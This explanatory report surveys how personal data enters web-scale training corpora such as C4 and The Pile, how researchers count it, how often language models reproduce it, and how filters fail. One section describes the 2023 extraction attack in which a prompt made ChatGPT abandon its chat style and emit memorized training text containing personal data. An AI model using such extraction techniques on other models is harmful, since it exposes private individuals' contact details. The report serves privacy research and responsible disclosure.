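# Personal data in Common Crawl, C4, The Pile and other web-scale training corpora

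## How personal data enters the corpora and how much has been counted

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its training corpus. Most of that text comes from the public web, where people write about themselves and each other. Programs that copy web pages in bulk therefore also copy people's phone numbers, family trees and accounts of illness. The builders of these corpora generally did not ask those people before collecting this information. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

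Models can repeat some of their training data, and lawyers dispute whether companies may collect it at all. Both problems depend on how much personal data the corpora hold. Researchers have fairly consistent counts of email addresses, contradictory counts of phone numbers, and very few counts of other personal data.

### From web page to corpus

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and makes the archive available for free. Its creators feared that otherwise only data-mining companies would have such a collection, according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022). Common Crawl publishes periodic snapshots, each with the raw pages, some metadata and a plain-text version.

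C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes from a single snapshot, that of April 2019. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, started from its plain text. Most of it was no use to them (menus, error messages, duplicates, gibberish), so they applied these rules:

- Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark and have at least three words.
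- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop pages that contain any word on a public blocklist of obscene words.
- Drop pages with "lorem ipsum" filler or a curly bracket (a sign of program code), and lines that mention Javascript.
- Keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that recurs.
- Drop pages that a language detector rates as less than 99% likely to be English.

The cleaning rules removed about eight-ninths of the snapshot's English text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 1.1 billion English documents before cleaning and 365 million after. The number of tokens, the word-like units used to measure corpora, fell from 1.4 trillion to 156 billion.

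None of C4's filtering rules concerns personal data. A page passes if it has enough well-formed, inoffensive English sentences, as many pages about private individuals do. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports a cluster of template-written pages in C4 from a reverse phone lookup site, each with its own phone number. The punctuation rule probably removes some contact details by accident, since a line containing only an email address rarely ends in a full stop.

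*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) combines 22 smaller datasets into an 825-gibibyte English corpus for EleutherAI, a group of volunteers. Its web portion, Pile-CC, makes up only 18% of the final mix, and Gao and colleagues extracted the text themselves from Common Crawl's raw pages. Other components bring in personal data through court opinions, chat logs from Ubuntu support channels, and patents that name their inventors. Another consists of 517,401 emails that US investigators collected from the energy company Enron during a fraud inquiry. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the people in those emails had no chance to consent to their inclusion.

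Gao and colleagues left such material in the Pile as a matter of policy. They argued that what counts as unsuitable text depends on the application, so the builders of a general-purpose corpus should document troubling content and let users decide. The documentation on personal data is thin. Biderman and colleagues expected the corpus to contain sensitive data but did not know how much, and they called a systematic search of every text impractical at that scale. Nobody notified the people concerned or analysed the likely effect on them. Biderman and colleagues answered "Not applicable" to the standard question of whether the dataset makes it possible to identify individuals, which is strange because the corpus includes Wikipedia and the Enron emails.

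Dodge and colleagues wrote that C4 likely contains some personal data, but they left both counting and removing it to future work. Their study traced where the text came from (Google's patent site is the largest single source) and examined what the cleaning removed. They found that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in white-aligned English.

### Counting identifiers in C4

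The count came two years later, when Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, searched the whole of C4 and The Pile. They began by sorting personal information into six classes:

- Birth-centred: traits present from birth, such as nationality or caste.
- Society-centred: statuses that develop over a life, such as immunisation.
- Social-based: memberships, such as a university or a softball team.
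- Character-based: strings of letters and digits that point to one person or a few.
- Records-based: documents such as health or financial files.
- Situation-based: times and places.

They also defined four levels of risk. Information is low risk if it only places someone in a large group, and medium risk if the group is small and the information reveals nothing sensitive. It is high risk if it singles out one person or reveals something sensitive about a small group, and extreme risk if it singles out one person and reveals something sensitive about them.

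The search then covered only the character-based class. This report calls such strings identifiers. They are dangerous if misused, and they follow conventions that a program can recognise. Nearly every figure below covers identifiers only. An email address is an identifier and is usually personal data. A paragraph about a named person's divorce is also personal data, but it may contain no identifier apart from the name.

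Subramani and colleagues used two detectors. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that combines text patterns with a trained model. The other detector is a set of regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns such as "three digits, three digits, four digits". Raw counts from either mean little without the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are real. The team therefore checked by hand 200 random detections of each type from C4 for each detector, 2,800 in all. Multiplying the number of detections by precision gives an estimate of the real total.

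| Type in C4 | Presidio: flagged | Precision | Estimate | Patterns: flagged | Precision | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 9,056,833 | 99% | 9.0 million | 8,707,343 | 74.5% | 6.5 million |
| Phone number | 19,592,273 | 95.5% | 18.7 million | 22,349,098 | 67.5% | 15.1 million |
| IP address | 1,890,090 | 26% | 491,000 | 1,425,070 | 38.5% | 549,000 |
| International bank account number | 4,777 | 98.5% | 4,700 | 53,806 | 7.5% | 4,000 |
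| Credit card number | 61,405 | 2.5% | 1,500 | 344,771 | 0.5% | 1,700 |
| US bank account number | 7,139,838 | 0.5% | 36,000 | not searched | | |
| US Social Security number | 2,352,339 | 0% | 0 | 5,344,044 | 0% | 0 |
| Personal name | 1,444,683,066 | 52% | 751 million | not searched | | |

The patterns flagged eleven times as many international bank account numbers as Presidio, mostly because they don't check the built-in checksum. After correction the two estimates nearly agree, which is some evidence that the method works. The credit card estimates look just as consistent but are less reliable, because they rest on five genuine hits in one sample of 200 and one in the other.

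C4 contains real Social Security numbers, although a random sample of 200 of Presidio's 2.35 million detections turned up none. Many of the flagged strings were something else, such as phone numbers. But a sample of 200 with no real numbers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 35,000 of the detections. Elsewhere in C4, Subramani and colleagues found a web page that listed the Social Security numbers of dead people with their full names and locations. A random sample of detections can easily miss data that appears in only a handful of documents.

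The 100 C4 documents with the most detections of personal data had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were lists of mobile phone numbers from various countries, with each user's full name and provider. Eight were US voter files from states such as Florida and Michigan, with names, addresses and voter identification numbers. Another eight were lists matching IP addresses to companies, five were family trees, and five were logs of bank transactions with account numbers. The rest were false alarms triggered by book numbers, product codes and map coordinates. These 100 documents are extreme cases and aren't representative of a typical page. About 98% of the documents with any detection had six or fewer.

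Identifiers sometimes appear close together. For each Presidio detection, the team checked the 200 characters on either side for a detection of another type. Almost 2.5% of the detections in C4 and nearly 3.4% of those in The Pile had such a neighbour. The share in C4 is low because names make up more than 97% of everything Presidio flagged there, and most names stand alone. The linked cases were often a name beside a phone number or an email address, a combination far more useful to a stalker or a fraudster than either item alone.

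### Ten corpora and a recount of The Pile

Elazar and colleagues extended the count to ten corpora and narrowed it to three types of identifier. They reused the earlier regular expressions, tightened the one for phone numbers, and added rules to exclude common false positives, such as rejecting a phone number if "ISBN", "DOI" or "#" appeared within 50 characters of it. To estimate precision, they checked up to 100 matches of each type in each corpus. The table gives their corrected estimates, with precision in brackets.

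| Corpus | Content | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) | 796,000 (56%) |
| mC4-en | Web pages | 201 million (92%) | 4 billion (66%) | 97.8 million (44%) |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 62.8 million (100%) | 107 million (91%) | 3.2 million (43%) |
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 364,000 (99%) | 533,000 (87%) | 70,000 (54%) |
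| RedPajama | Mixed | 35.2 million (100%) | 70.2 million (94%) | 1.1 million (30%) |
| The Pile | Mixed | 19.8 million (43%) | 38 million (65%) | 4 million (48%) |
| S2ORC | Academic papers | 630,000 (100%) | 1.4 million (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 418,000 (97%) | 227,000 (31%) | 0 (0%) |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 636,000 (94%) | 1 million (7%) | 0 (0%) |
| The Stack | Program code | 4.3 million (53%) | 45.4 million (9%) | 4.4 million (55%) |

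The C4 results fit the earlier ones well. Counts from three detectors now range from 6.5 to 9.0 million for email addresses and from 15 to 20 million for phone numbers. OSCAR has slightly more documents than C4 (432 million against 365 million) but about eight times as many email addresses. Its longer documents explain part of the difference, and C4's punctuation rule may explain some of the rest.

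The figures are less reliable outside ordinary web text. The 100% precision for phone numbers in S2ORC comes from checking one number. In mC4-en, checking 100 matches leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which across 6.2 billion raw matches is more than half a billion phone numbers. Precision is also much lower where long numbers have other uses. The phone pattern matched 505 million strings in The Stack, of which about one in eleven was a phone number.

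The Pile mixes web pages with code, mathematics and academic papers, so pattern matching for personal data is likely to be less accurate on it. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports a recount with new detectors, done partly to assemble verified examples for a test of what models memorize. The recount found 12.6 million email addresses, compared with 19.8 million in the earlier count by Elazar and colleagues, and 4.4 million IP addresses, compared with 4 million. It found about 0.3 million phone numbers, all in US and Canadian format, which is less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate of 38 million.

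The patterns account for part of the difference. The older one accepts ten digits after a space, whatever follows them, so it also matches the first ten digits of longer numbers, such as a twelve-digit property reference in C4. The new pattern rejects a match if another digit follows, and it requires a valid area code and exchange code under the North American numbering plan. It also discards a match if the preceding 20 characters include one of about twenty words, such as "patent", "serial" or "tracking", or if the preceding text contains too few letters. A separate pattern catches numbers with the +1 country code, which the older detector missed. Together, these changes cut the raw matches from 58.5 million to 1.4 million, of which only about a fifth are real. Numbers in computer text can look like phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type, begins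 with 214, the area code for Dallas.

Stricter rules can also reject real phone numbers. A bare column of numbers would fail the requirement for letters in the preceding text. A ten-digit mobile number from another country could pass the older pattern, and a human checker might well accept it, but it would fail the North American test unless its first digits fit. This case is plausible because the mobile phone lists in C4 came from several countries, though nobody has measured how many such numbers The Pile holds.

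The patterns do not fully explain the disagreement, because the two teams also got different results for the same detector. Elazar and colleagues found that 65% of their phone matches in The Pile were genuine. Subramani, Ghate and Diab graded that detector on the same corpus and found a precision of nearly zero. The first team checked 100 matches from a random set of 100,000 documents. The second checked 250 detections for each type and detector, divided among five groups of sources (academic, dialogue, internet, prose and miscellaneous). This division can give more weight to sources where ten-digit strings are seldom phone numbers. The second team describes no reweighting by group when it turns precision into expected totals, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the sampling explains. The 23.2 million phone numbers that Presidio flagged in The Pile in 2023 do not confirm the higher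 figure, because the 2023 team hand-checked only C4.

The number of phone numbers in The Pile is still uncertain by two orders of magnitude. The email counts are much more reliable. In 2023, Presidio and the regular expressions of Subramani and colleagues each flagged between 13 and 14 million email addresses there, close to the 2026 estimate. The detector that Elazar and colleagues used has low precision for email in The Pile, partly because it flagged citation marks in academic papers, which also use the @ sign, as addresses.

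All of these figures count occurrences rather than people. Elazar and colleagues point out that government offices also have phone numbers and email addresses. The same address can also recur on thousands of pages. They found that more than 60% of the documents in The Pile are exact duplicates, which they attribute to the deliberate repetition of some sources.

### What the counts leave out

Precision can be used to correct for false alarms, but correcting for misses requires recall, the share of real items that a detector flags, and none of these studies reports it. Measuring recall takes documents in which somebody has marked every real identifier, including those the detector overlooked. Subramani and colleagues had no such documents and wrote that misses cannot be measured without them. They did their checking themselves because hiring crowdworkers would have shown people's private details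 to more strangers. The 2026 team kept its annotation in-house for the same reason.

A small team should still be able to get a rough figure for email addresses by reading 1,000 random C4 documents in full, which would contain about 25 addresses on the estimates above. This approach is impractical for rarer types. On the same estimates, a reader would have to go through about 10,000 documents for each US bank account number and more than 200,000 for each credit card number. Until someone does this work, the corrected totals cover only what the detectors can find, and the true totals are probably higher.

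The larger omission is personal data without a fixed format, such as names. Subramani and colleagues could not write a workable regular expression for names, and Elazar and colleagues left them out. Presidio, a model-based tool, flagged 1.4 billion items as names in C4 and 3.3 billion in The Pile, but about half of those in C4 were not names. Subramani, Ghate and Diab also judged such tools infeasibly slow for corpora of this size.

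None of the studies covered here counted street addresses in C4 or The Pile, although the voter files contain many. Software can search for them. In the audit of image data in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Presidio flagged 370,000 street addresses in 12.8 million captions.

Facts about a person's life are even harder to count, because often no single phrase identifies the person. Subramani and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding from 2000 that sex, date of birth and postal code together single out 87% of people in the United States. None of the three would qualify as an identifier in any of the counts above. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) describes a set of online reviews of health services that mention few people by name. Some of them still recount a relative's illness in detail, with times and places that could identify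 the patient.

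## When models reproduce personal data from their training text

Language models reproduce some email addresses and phone numbers from their training text character for character, even though they are much smaller than that text and can't keep all of it. The Pile is hundreds of gigabytes, while a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is a few gigabytes. How often models reproduce personal data depends heavily on the test, and two 2026 studies that tried to measure this for identifiers got very different results.

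### Why a model stores a rare string

During training, a model reads a document token by token and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the document:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log f(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $f$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Learning general patterns of grammar and topic greatly lowers the loss on ordinary prose, but it doesn't help a model predict ten random digits. A model that can only guess gives each digit a probability of 1/10, for a total loss of 10 × ln 10, or about 23. If the model has stored the number, the loss is close to zero. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model that had memorized every continuation in its corpus would be optimal by this measure.

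A large model's average loss can be almost as low on new text as on its training text, even if its loss on a few training passages is unusually low. Many researchers relied on the average when they doubted that models often reproduced their training text in practice. The average loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of verbatim memorization. Suppose a training document contains a prefix of *p* tokens followed by a string *s*. The model has memorized *s* with *p* tokens of context if, given that prefix, it produces exactly *s* under greedy decoding (choosing the most probable token at every step). In the paper's example, the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues the first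 four words with "555-6789", it has memorized the number.

This test, prefix completion, requires a copy of the corpus, so it measures what a model has memorized, not what someone without the corpus could extract. Researchers can also give the model a person's name and ask for, say, an email address. In untargeted sampling, they generate large amounts of text and look for matches with the corpus.

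### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 untargeted samples and picked out 1,800 suspicious ones, for example because GPT-2 assigned them a much higher probability than a file-compression program would suggest. OpenAI then checked these against the training data, and 604 contained memorized text. Most of it was material such as news, log files and licences, but 46 samples named individuals outside the news and 32 held contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One sample gave a person's full name, street address, email address, phone number and fax number.

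The team also found that a model can reproduce text from a single training document if the document repeats that text enough times. The document they studied listed Reddit links, some of them many times. Among the links they tested, the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) produced every one that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced none without extra help.

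The 2022 study measured these effects in the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on The Pile. Carlini and colleagues gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. Their main sample deliberately over-represents repeated passages, so its percentages are useful for comparing models and prompts but don't describe the corpus as a whole. When model size increased tenfold, the share of passages completed correctly rose 19 percentage points. Passages with more copies in the corpus were easier to extract, as were passages prompted with more context. GPT-J, the largest model at 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450.

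Some of these completions could have been good guesses, so the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different data. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of GPT-Neo's correct completions were therefore recalled from its training data. Rates were much lower in a truly random sample of The Pile, where GPT-J completed about 7% even with long prompts. The team concluded that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the corpus. Text that occurred only once was rarely memorized.

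Other models memorized far less. A conventional 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on C4 completed an average of 3.6% of the passages that occurred fewer than 35 times. OPT is a family of models trained on a cleaned-up corpus that partly overlaps with The Pile. Its 66-billion-parameter version completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful curation had reduced memorization or whether the slightly different data had changed which passages the model memorized.

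Prefix completion might exaggerate the practical risk, since an outsider wouldn't have the prefixes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-J in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). GPT-J completed 5,010 passages from their true prefixes, and 1,799 of these also appeared in untargeted sampling, though only after the team had generated several hundred billion tokens. Another 618 appeared only in sampling. The team also generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models, and between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was in strings of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

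ChatGPT appeared much safer under ordinary prompting, when only 0.02% of the tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind it, came from such strings. The team then found a kind of prompt that made the model drop its chat style, and they extracted over 10,000 distinct passages with $200 worth of queries. Since OpenAI had not published its corpus, they confirmed the matches in nine terabytes of public training data, including The Pile and C4. Of the 15,000 outputs they searched for personal data, 16.9% contained some that also appeared in those corpora. This percentage applies to outputs produced by the attack, and it counts web addresses and social media handles as well as phone numbers and street addresses.

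The same study shows that a chatbot can pass a standard memorization test because its chat training mostly hides memorized text without removing it. The team took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the chat model the true prefix of each. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a sibling model without the conversational training completed 75%. Nasr and colleagues reported the flaw to OpenAI 90 days before publishing. Their method did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

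### Two tests of email addresses and phone numbers

These studies counted copied text of any kind. Subramani, Ghate and Diab tested only identifiers, using the 483 they had verified by hand while recounting The Pile. They gave six Pythia models, all trained on The Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each identifier. The largest model completed 13.6% exactly and the smallest 2.7%. The last column below is calculated from the percentages for each type.

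| Parameters | Email addresses (214) | IP addresses (127) | Phone numbers (61) | Phone numbers with +1 (81) | All exact completions (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 13 |
| 410 million | 8.4% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 32 |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 40 |
| 1.4 billion | 16.4% | 11.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 53 |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 62 |
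| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 66 |

The largest model reproduced 42 of 214 email addresses but only 2 of 61 phone numbers without a country code. Models of every size reproduced between one and three of those phone numbers, too few to show a trend across sizes. Phone numbers do seem harder to memorize than email addresses. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that don't write strictly from left to right, also found very few memorized email addresses and no phone numbers, though it tested only small models for this.

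The overall 13.6% depends on the mix of types of personal data in the sample, where phone numbers are heavily over-represented. Weighting the results by the estimated number of each type in The Pile would give about 18%.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab also scored partial matches, which are harder to interpret. They divided the edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to correct the output) by the length of the true string, then subtracted the result from one. If the true address is maria@example.com and the model writes peter@example.com, the score is 0.71, although the model has named the wrong person. An average score of 0.34 from ten-token prompts is therefore weak evidence of memorization. The largest model also got 20% of area codes right, but it may have inferred them from a city name earlier in the document rather than memorized them.

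The exact completions may also include guesses. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed the tests in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* to find out how many. They used three mGPT models trained on mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, and collected passages in 32 languages that contained a person's name, an email address and a phone number. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model completed 527 of the email addresses (1.08%) and 118 of the phone numbers (0.23%).

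They then measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters shared by $p$ and the answer $s$, and $|s|$ is the length of the answer, all after removing capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For an email address, they drop the ending (such as ".com"), score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, and average the two scores, weighted by length.

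An invented prompt might read "For moorings, contact Mirela Tomsen of Norvik Boats". If the address is mtomsen@norvik.example, the prompt contains "tomsen", six of the seven characters before the @ sign, and all six of "norvik". The score is (6 + 6) / (7 + 6), or 0.92, and most people could guess the address. If the address is seagull84@kelp.example, the longest runs of characters it shares with the prompt are "se" before the @ sign and "el" in "kelp". The score is (2 + 2) / (9 + 4), or 0.31, and a model that produces this address correctly was almost certainly trained on text containing it.

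Nearly all the hits were guessable. Email addresses had an average score of 0.90 where the 13-billion-parameter model succeeded and 0.50 where it failed, and phone numbers averaged 0.85 and 0.18. The prompt often contained a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. The model almost never succeeded on email addresses that scored below 0.5, though there were a few such hits, including a Belarusian address with a score of 0.

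The most persuasive evidence for guessing comes from 16,826 further passages that contained email addresses but were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model completed these about as often as passages from the training data.

Asking for a person's details by name produced even fewer matches, mostly Gmail addresses built from the person's name. Untargeted sampling produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, under 0.3% of the candidates of each type. Some of the phone numbers may be real only by chance, because mC4 contains so many that an invented number can easily match one.

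### Why the results differ

Guessing from clues in the prompt can't fully explain the gap between Pythia's 19.6% and mGPT's 1.08%, because the mGPT prompts were full of clues too. Language can't fully explain it either, because mGPT completed only 21 of about 2,000 addresses in the English passages, again roughly 1%. Luo and colleagues may have lowered mGPT's score by cutting its output off after 15 tokens, which could make a correct but long address count as a miss.

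How the studies chose addresses probably matters more. Subramani, Ghate and Diab sampled from all detections in The Pile, so an address that appeared a thousand times was a thousand times as likely to be picked as one that appeared once. The Pile also contains many duplicate documents. Many of the 42 completed addresses may therefore be widely copied, such as a software maintainer's contact in a licence file. Luo and colleagues required a name, an email address and a phone number close together, which favours contact pages that may exist in only a few copies.

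Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on addresses in the Enron emails, and it completed 0.95% of them. GPT-J is close in size to the largest Pythia and was trained on the same corpus, so the rate can be twenty times lower for a different selection of addresses.

A model with a low completion rate can still leak addresses. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-J in which 5,000 nearly empty prompts, none containing a name, produced an average of 374 distinct addresses that occur in the Enron emails. The model may have composed a few of these by combining common names with the company's domain, but the total is still much higher than one would expect from Luo and colleagues' description of untargeted leakage from mGPT as "negligible".

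Models don't always memorize strings that are repeated often in their training data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Identifiers in document headers were among the most frequent strings in one dataset, but the models memorized them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger.

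The disagreement should be fairly easy to settle because The Pile and the Pythia models are public. Someone would need to compute the overlap score for the 42 addresses, count how often each occurs in The Pile, and run the same test on addresses Pythia never saw. Until then, 13.6% is best read as an upper estimate of recall for that sample.

### Whether a correct guess does less harm

The difference between recalling personal data and guessing it matters in practice, even though a person who gets unwanted calls won't care which one produced their number. Someone who knows that Mirela Tomsen works at Norvik Boats can try the obvious address without a model, so a correct guess gives them little. If the model recalls seagull84, they learn something they couldn't have worked out. Removing an address from the corpus can prevent recall, but not a guess based on the owner's name and employer.

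This argument works for email addresses but is much weaker for facts about someone's life, where a confident guess about a person's health or religion can do damage whether or not it is right. Models can also make errors when they draw on memorized text. In one sample that Carlini and colleagues collected, GPT-2 described a real murder from 2013 and attributed it to a victim of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando.

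Reproducing personal data can cause harm even if the data was once public. Carlini and colleagues refer to contextual integrity, the idea that information remains subject to the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. The person whose full contact details came out of GPT-2 had posted them for a software project, not for anyone using a chatbot. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the original web pages.

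### Commercial models

There is little evidence on current commercial models. The ChatGPT results are from 2023, and developers mostly keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't use prefix completion. In most recent work, researchers instead ask models about people by name.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters on facts about 200 people, checking whether each model gave the true fact a higher probability than invented alternatives. The association between person and fact was stronger for larger models and for people with a larger web presence. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) extended this approach to eight models, five of which, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, were available only through a company's interface. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) found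 in user studies with 458 participants that GPT-4o could predict 11 of 50 features of ordinary people with at least 60% accuracy.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old. The result also doesn't distinguish memorization from inference, for the same reason as with email addresses. A name is often a clue to someone's sex, origin and first language. Where most people share a trait, such as being right-handed, a model can exceed 60% accuracy without any information about the person.

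Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given text was in its training set. People who only want to know whether a company used their data might hope to use it. It can work on text that a model has memorized strongly, and Nasr and colleagues used it to pick out copied passages from ChatGPT's output. But when Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on ordinary passages with email addresses, the average scores were between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. A fair test also needs comparable text that the model has never seen, which is hard to find after training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes building that comparison set afterwards from identifiers that already occur in the data.

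## What filtering removes and what it leaves

Most corpus builders who filter out personal data search for only two or three types of identifier. This removes many email addresses but does little about names, street addresses or accounts of someone's illness. Even an accurate detector misses millions of items in web-scale data. Developers can also act during or after training, but those methods have gaps too, and the one with a mathematical guarantee makes models much weaker.

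### A filter step by step

Dolma is an English corpus of three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI published alongside its open OLMo models. Most of it comes from 25 Common Crawl snapshots. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, describe a filter that works as follows:

- Regular expressions search each document for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.
- If a document has five or fewer matches, the filter masks each one, replacing it with a marker that names its type.
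- If a document has six or more matches, the filter drops the whole document.

The team drops pages dense with contact details because they probably contain other personal data too. This works well for a list of mobile phone numbers. But only three types of personal data count towards the threshold, so a voter file with names, home addresses and voter numbers has no matches and passes through the filter unchanged.

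Masking also leaves the surrounding text unchanged. Suppose a page reads "Mirela Tomsen is recovering from surgery; write to her at mtomsen@norvik.example". Masking removes the email address, but her name and the mention of surgery remain.

Soldaini and colleagues varied the rules by source. Because Reddit posts are short, they removed the whole post if it contained even one match. For program code, they also removed files in which a second tool found passwords or similar secrets. They used peS2o, an existing collection of academic papers, without changes, so its email addresses remained.

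The filter seems to reduce model quality very little. The team trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data and found no difference in performance between removing the identifiers and replacing them with markers.

### Dolma's figures don't fit C4's

Soldaini and colleagues report that Dolma's filter masked matches in 0.02% of the Common Crawl documents and dropped another 0.001%. These figures are very hard to reconcile with the rate in C4, which has about two email addresses per 100 documents. Even if each C4 document with email addresses had five of them, 0.4% of the documents would contain addresses, 20 times the share that Dolma's filter masked. This estimate leaves out phone numbers, which are more common than email addresses in C4.

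Neither the detector nor C4's punctuation rule explains the gap. According to Subramani, Ghate and Diab, Dolma used the detectors of Elazar and colleagues, which found millions of email addresses in C4. Dolma also has a punctuation rule similar to C4's.

The published figures may be fractions mislabeled as percentages. If so, the filter would have masked matches in 2% of documents and dropped 0.1%, which would fit C4 much better. This is only a guess, and it is at odds with Soldaini and colleagues' description of the affected share as tiny. Since Dolma is public, anyone could check by counting the markers in it.

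### Why builders use patterns

Matching text against patterns is fast. In a test with C4's cleaning rules, Dolma's software needed 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, a server with 192 virtual processors could process Dolma's 200 terabytes of raw text in about five days. A detector needing 100 times as much computation would take the same server nearly a year and a half. Soldaini and colleagues, who built Dolma, ruled out Presidio as impractical at this scale and accepted some loss of accuracy by using patterns instead.

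Patterns recognise strings only by their form. Dolma's detectors miss US phone numbers written with +1 and all addresses in IPv6, the newer format for IP addresses. They would probably also miss an email address written as "maria at example dot com" to avoid spam. Patterns also cannot reliably find facts about a person's health or family.

More recent corpora use much the same method. FineWeb, an English corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024 and later extended with newer snapshots, masks email addresses and public IP addresses. Its builders decided not to mask phone numbers because the patterns for detecting them produced too many false positives. This concern is reasonable, since such patterns performed badly on The Pile. FineWeb2, the 2025 multilingual version, masks the same two types.

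### A hundred million missed faces

If a detector has recall $r$ and a dataset contains $N$ real items, the detector misses

$$N(1 - r)$$

of them. With a recall of 90% and a billion items, it misses 100 million.

DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset for training image models, consists of 12.8 billion pairs of images and captions from Common Crawl snapshots between 2014 and 2022. Its curators distribute links with software that downloads the images and blurs any face their detector found. In the curators' own evaluation, the detector had a recall of 90.53%.

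*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* sampled a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. The audit team ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 of these to look for faces the first had missed. Rekognition found faces in 1,445 images where the first detector had found none. The team checked these images by hand and found real human faces in 854; the rest contained drawings or were errors. This suggests that the first detector missed real faces in about 109 million images across the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 100 to 119 million.

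The true number is probably higher, because Rekognition also misses some faces and the estimate leaves out images where the first detector found one face but overlooked another. Most of the missed faces, though, were smaller than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, so many would be hard to recognise from the face alone. A name in the caption or the image made 52 of the 854 easier to identify, and 48 images showed young children.

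Blurring gives limited protection even to the faces that the detector found. Users can turn it off when they download the images. The dataset also lists the position of every detected face, which would help anyone who wanted to collect the faces.

The audit also found data inside the images themselves, which a caption filter would miss. A keyword search for résumés and cover letters returned 3,770 samples. The team removed the illegible and obviously fake ones, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and counted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and graduation year. This left 168 documents, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the full dataset at 95% confidence. The lower figure is a cautious minimum, since many real people have no public profile to match. Some of the résumés listed the applicant's disability, religion, criminal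 record or children's birth dates.

Photographs also carry hidden metadata. About 102,000 images in the sample had location tags, and when the team extracted the tags again for 5,000 of them, 28.6% gave precise coordinates. That suggests the sample, which is one-thousandth of the dataset, contains roughly 29,000 photographs with precise coordinates. Deleting these tags would be easy, but the download software extracts and stores them.

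### Deduplication

Apart from masking, removing repeated text is the easiest remedy, and most builders already do it to make training more efficient. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in a model's output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. They also found that existing methods for detecting memorized text performed close to chance on passages that occurred only once.

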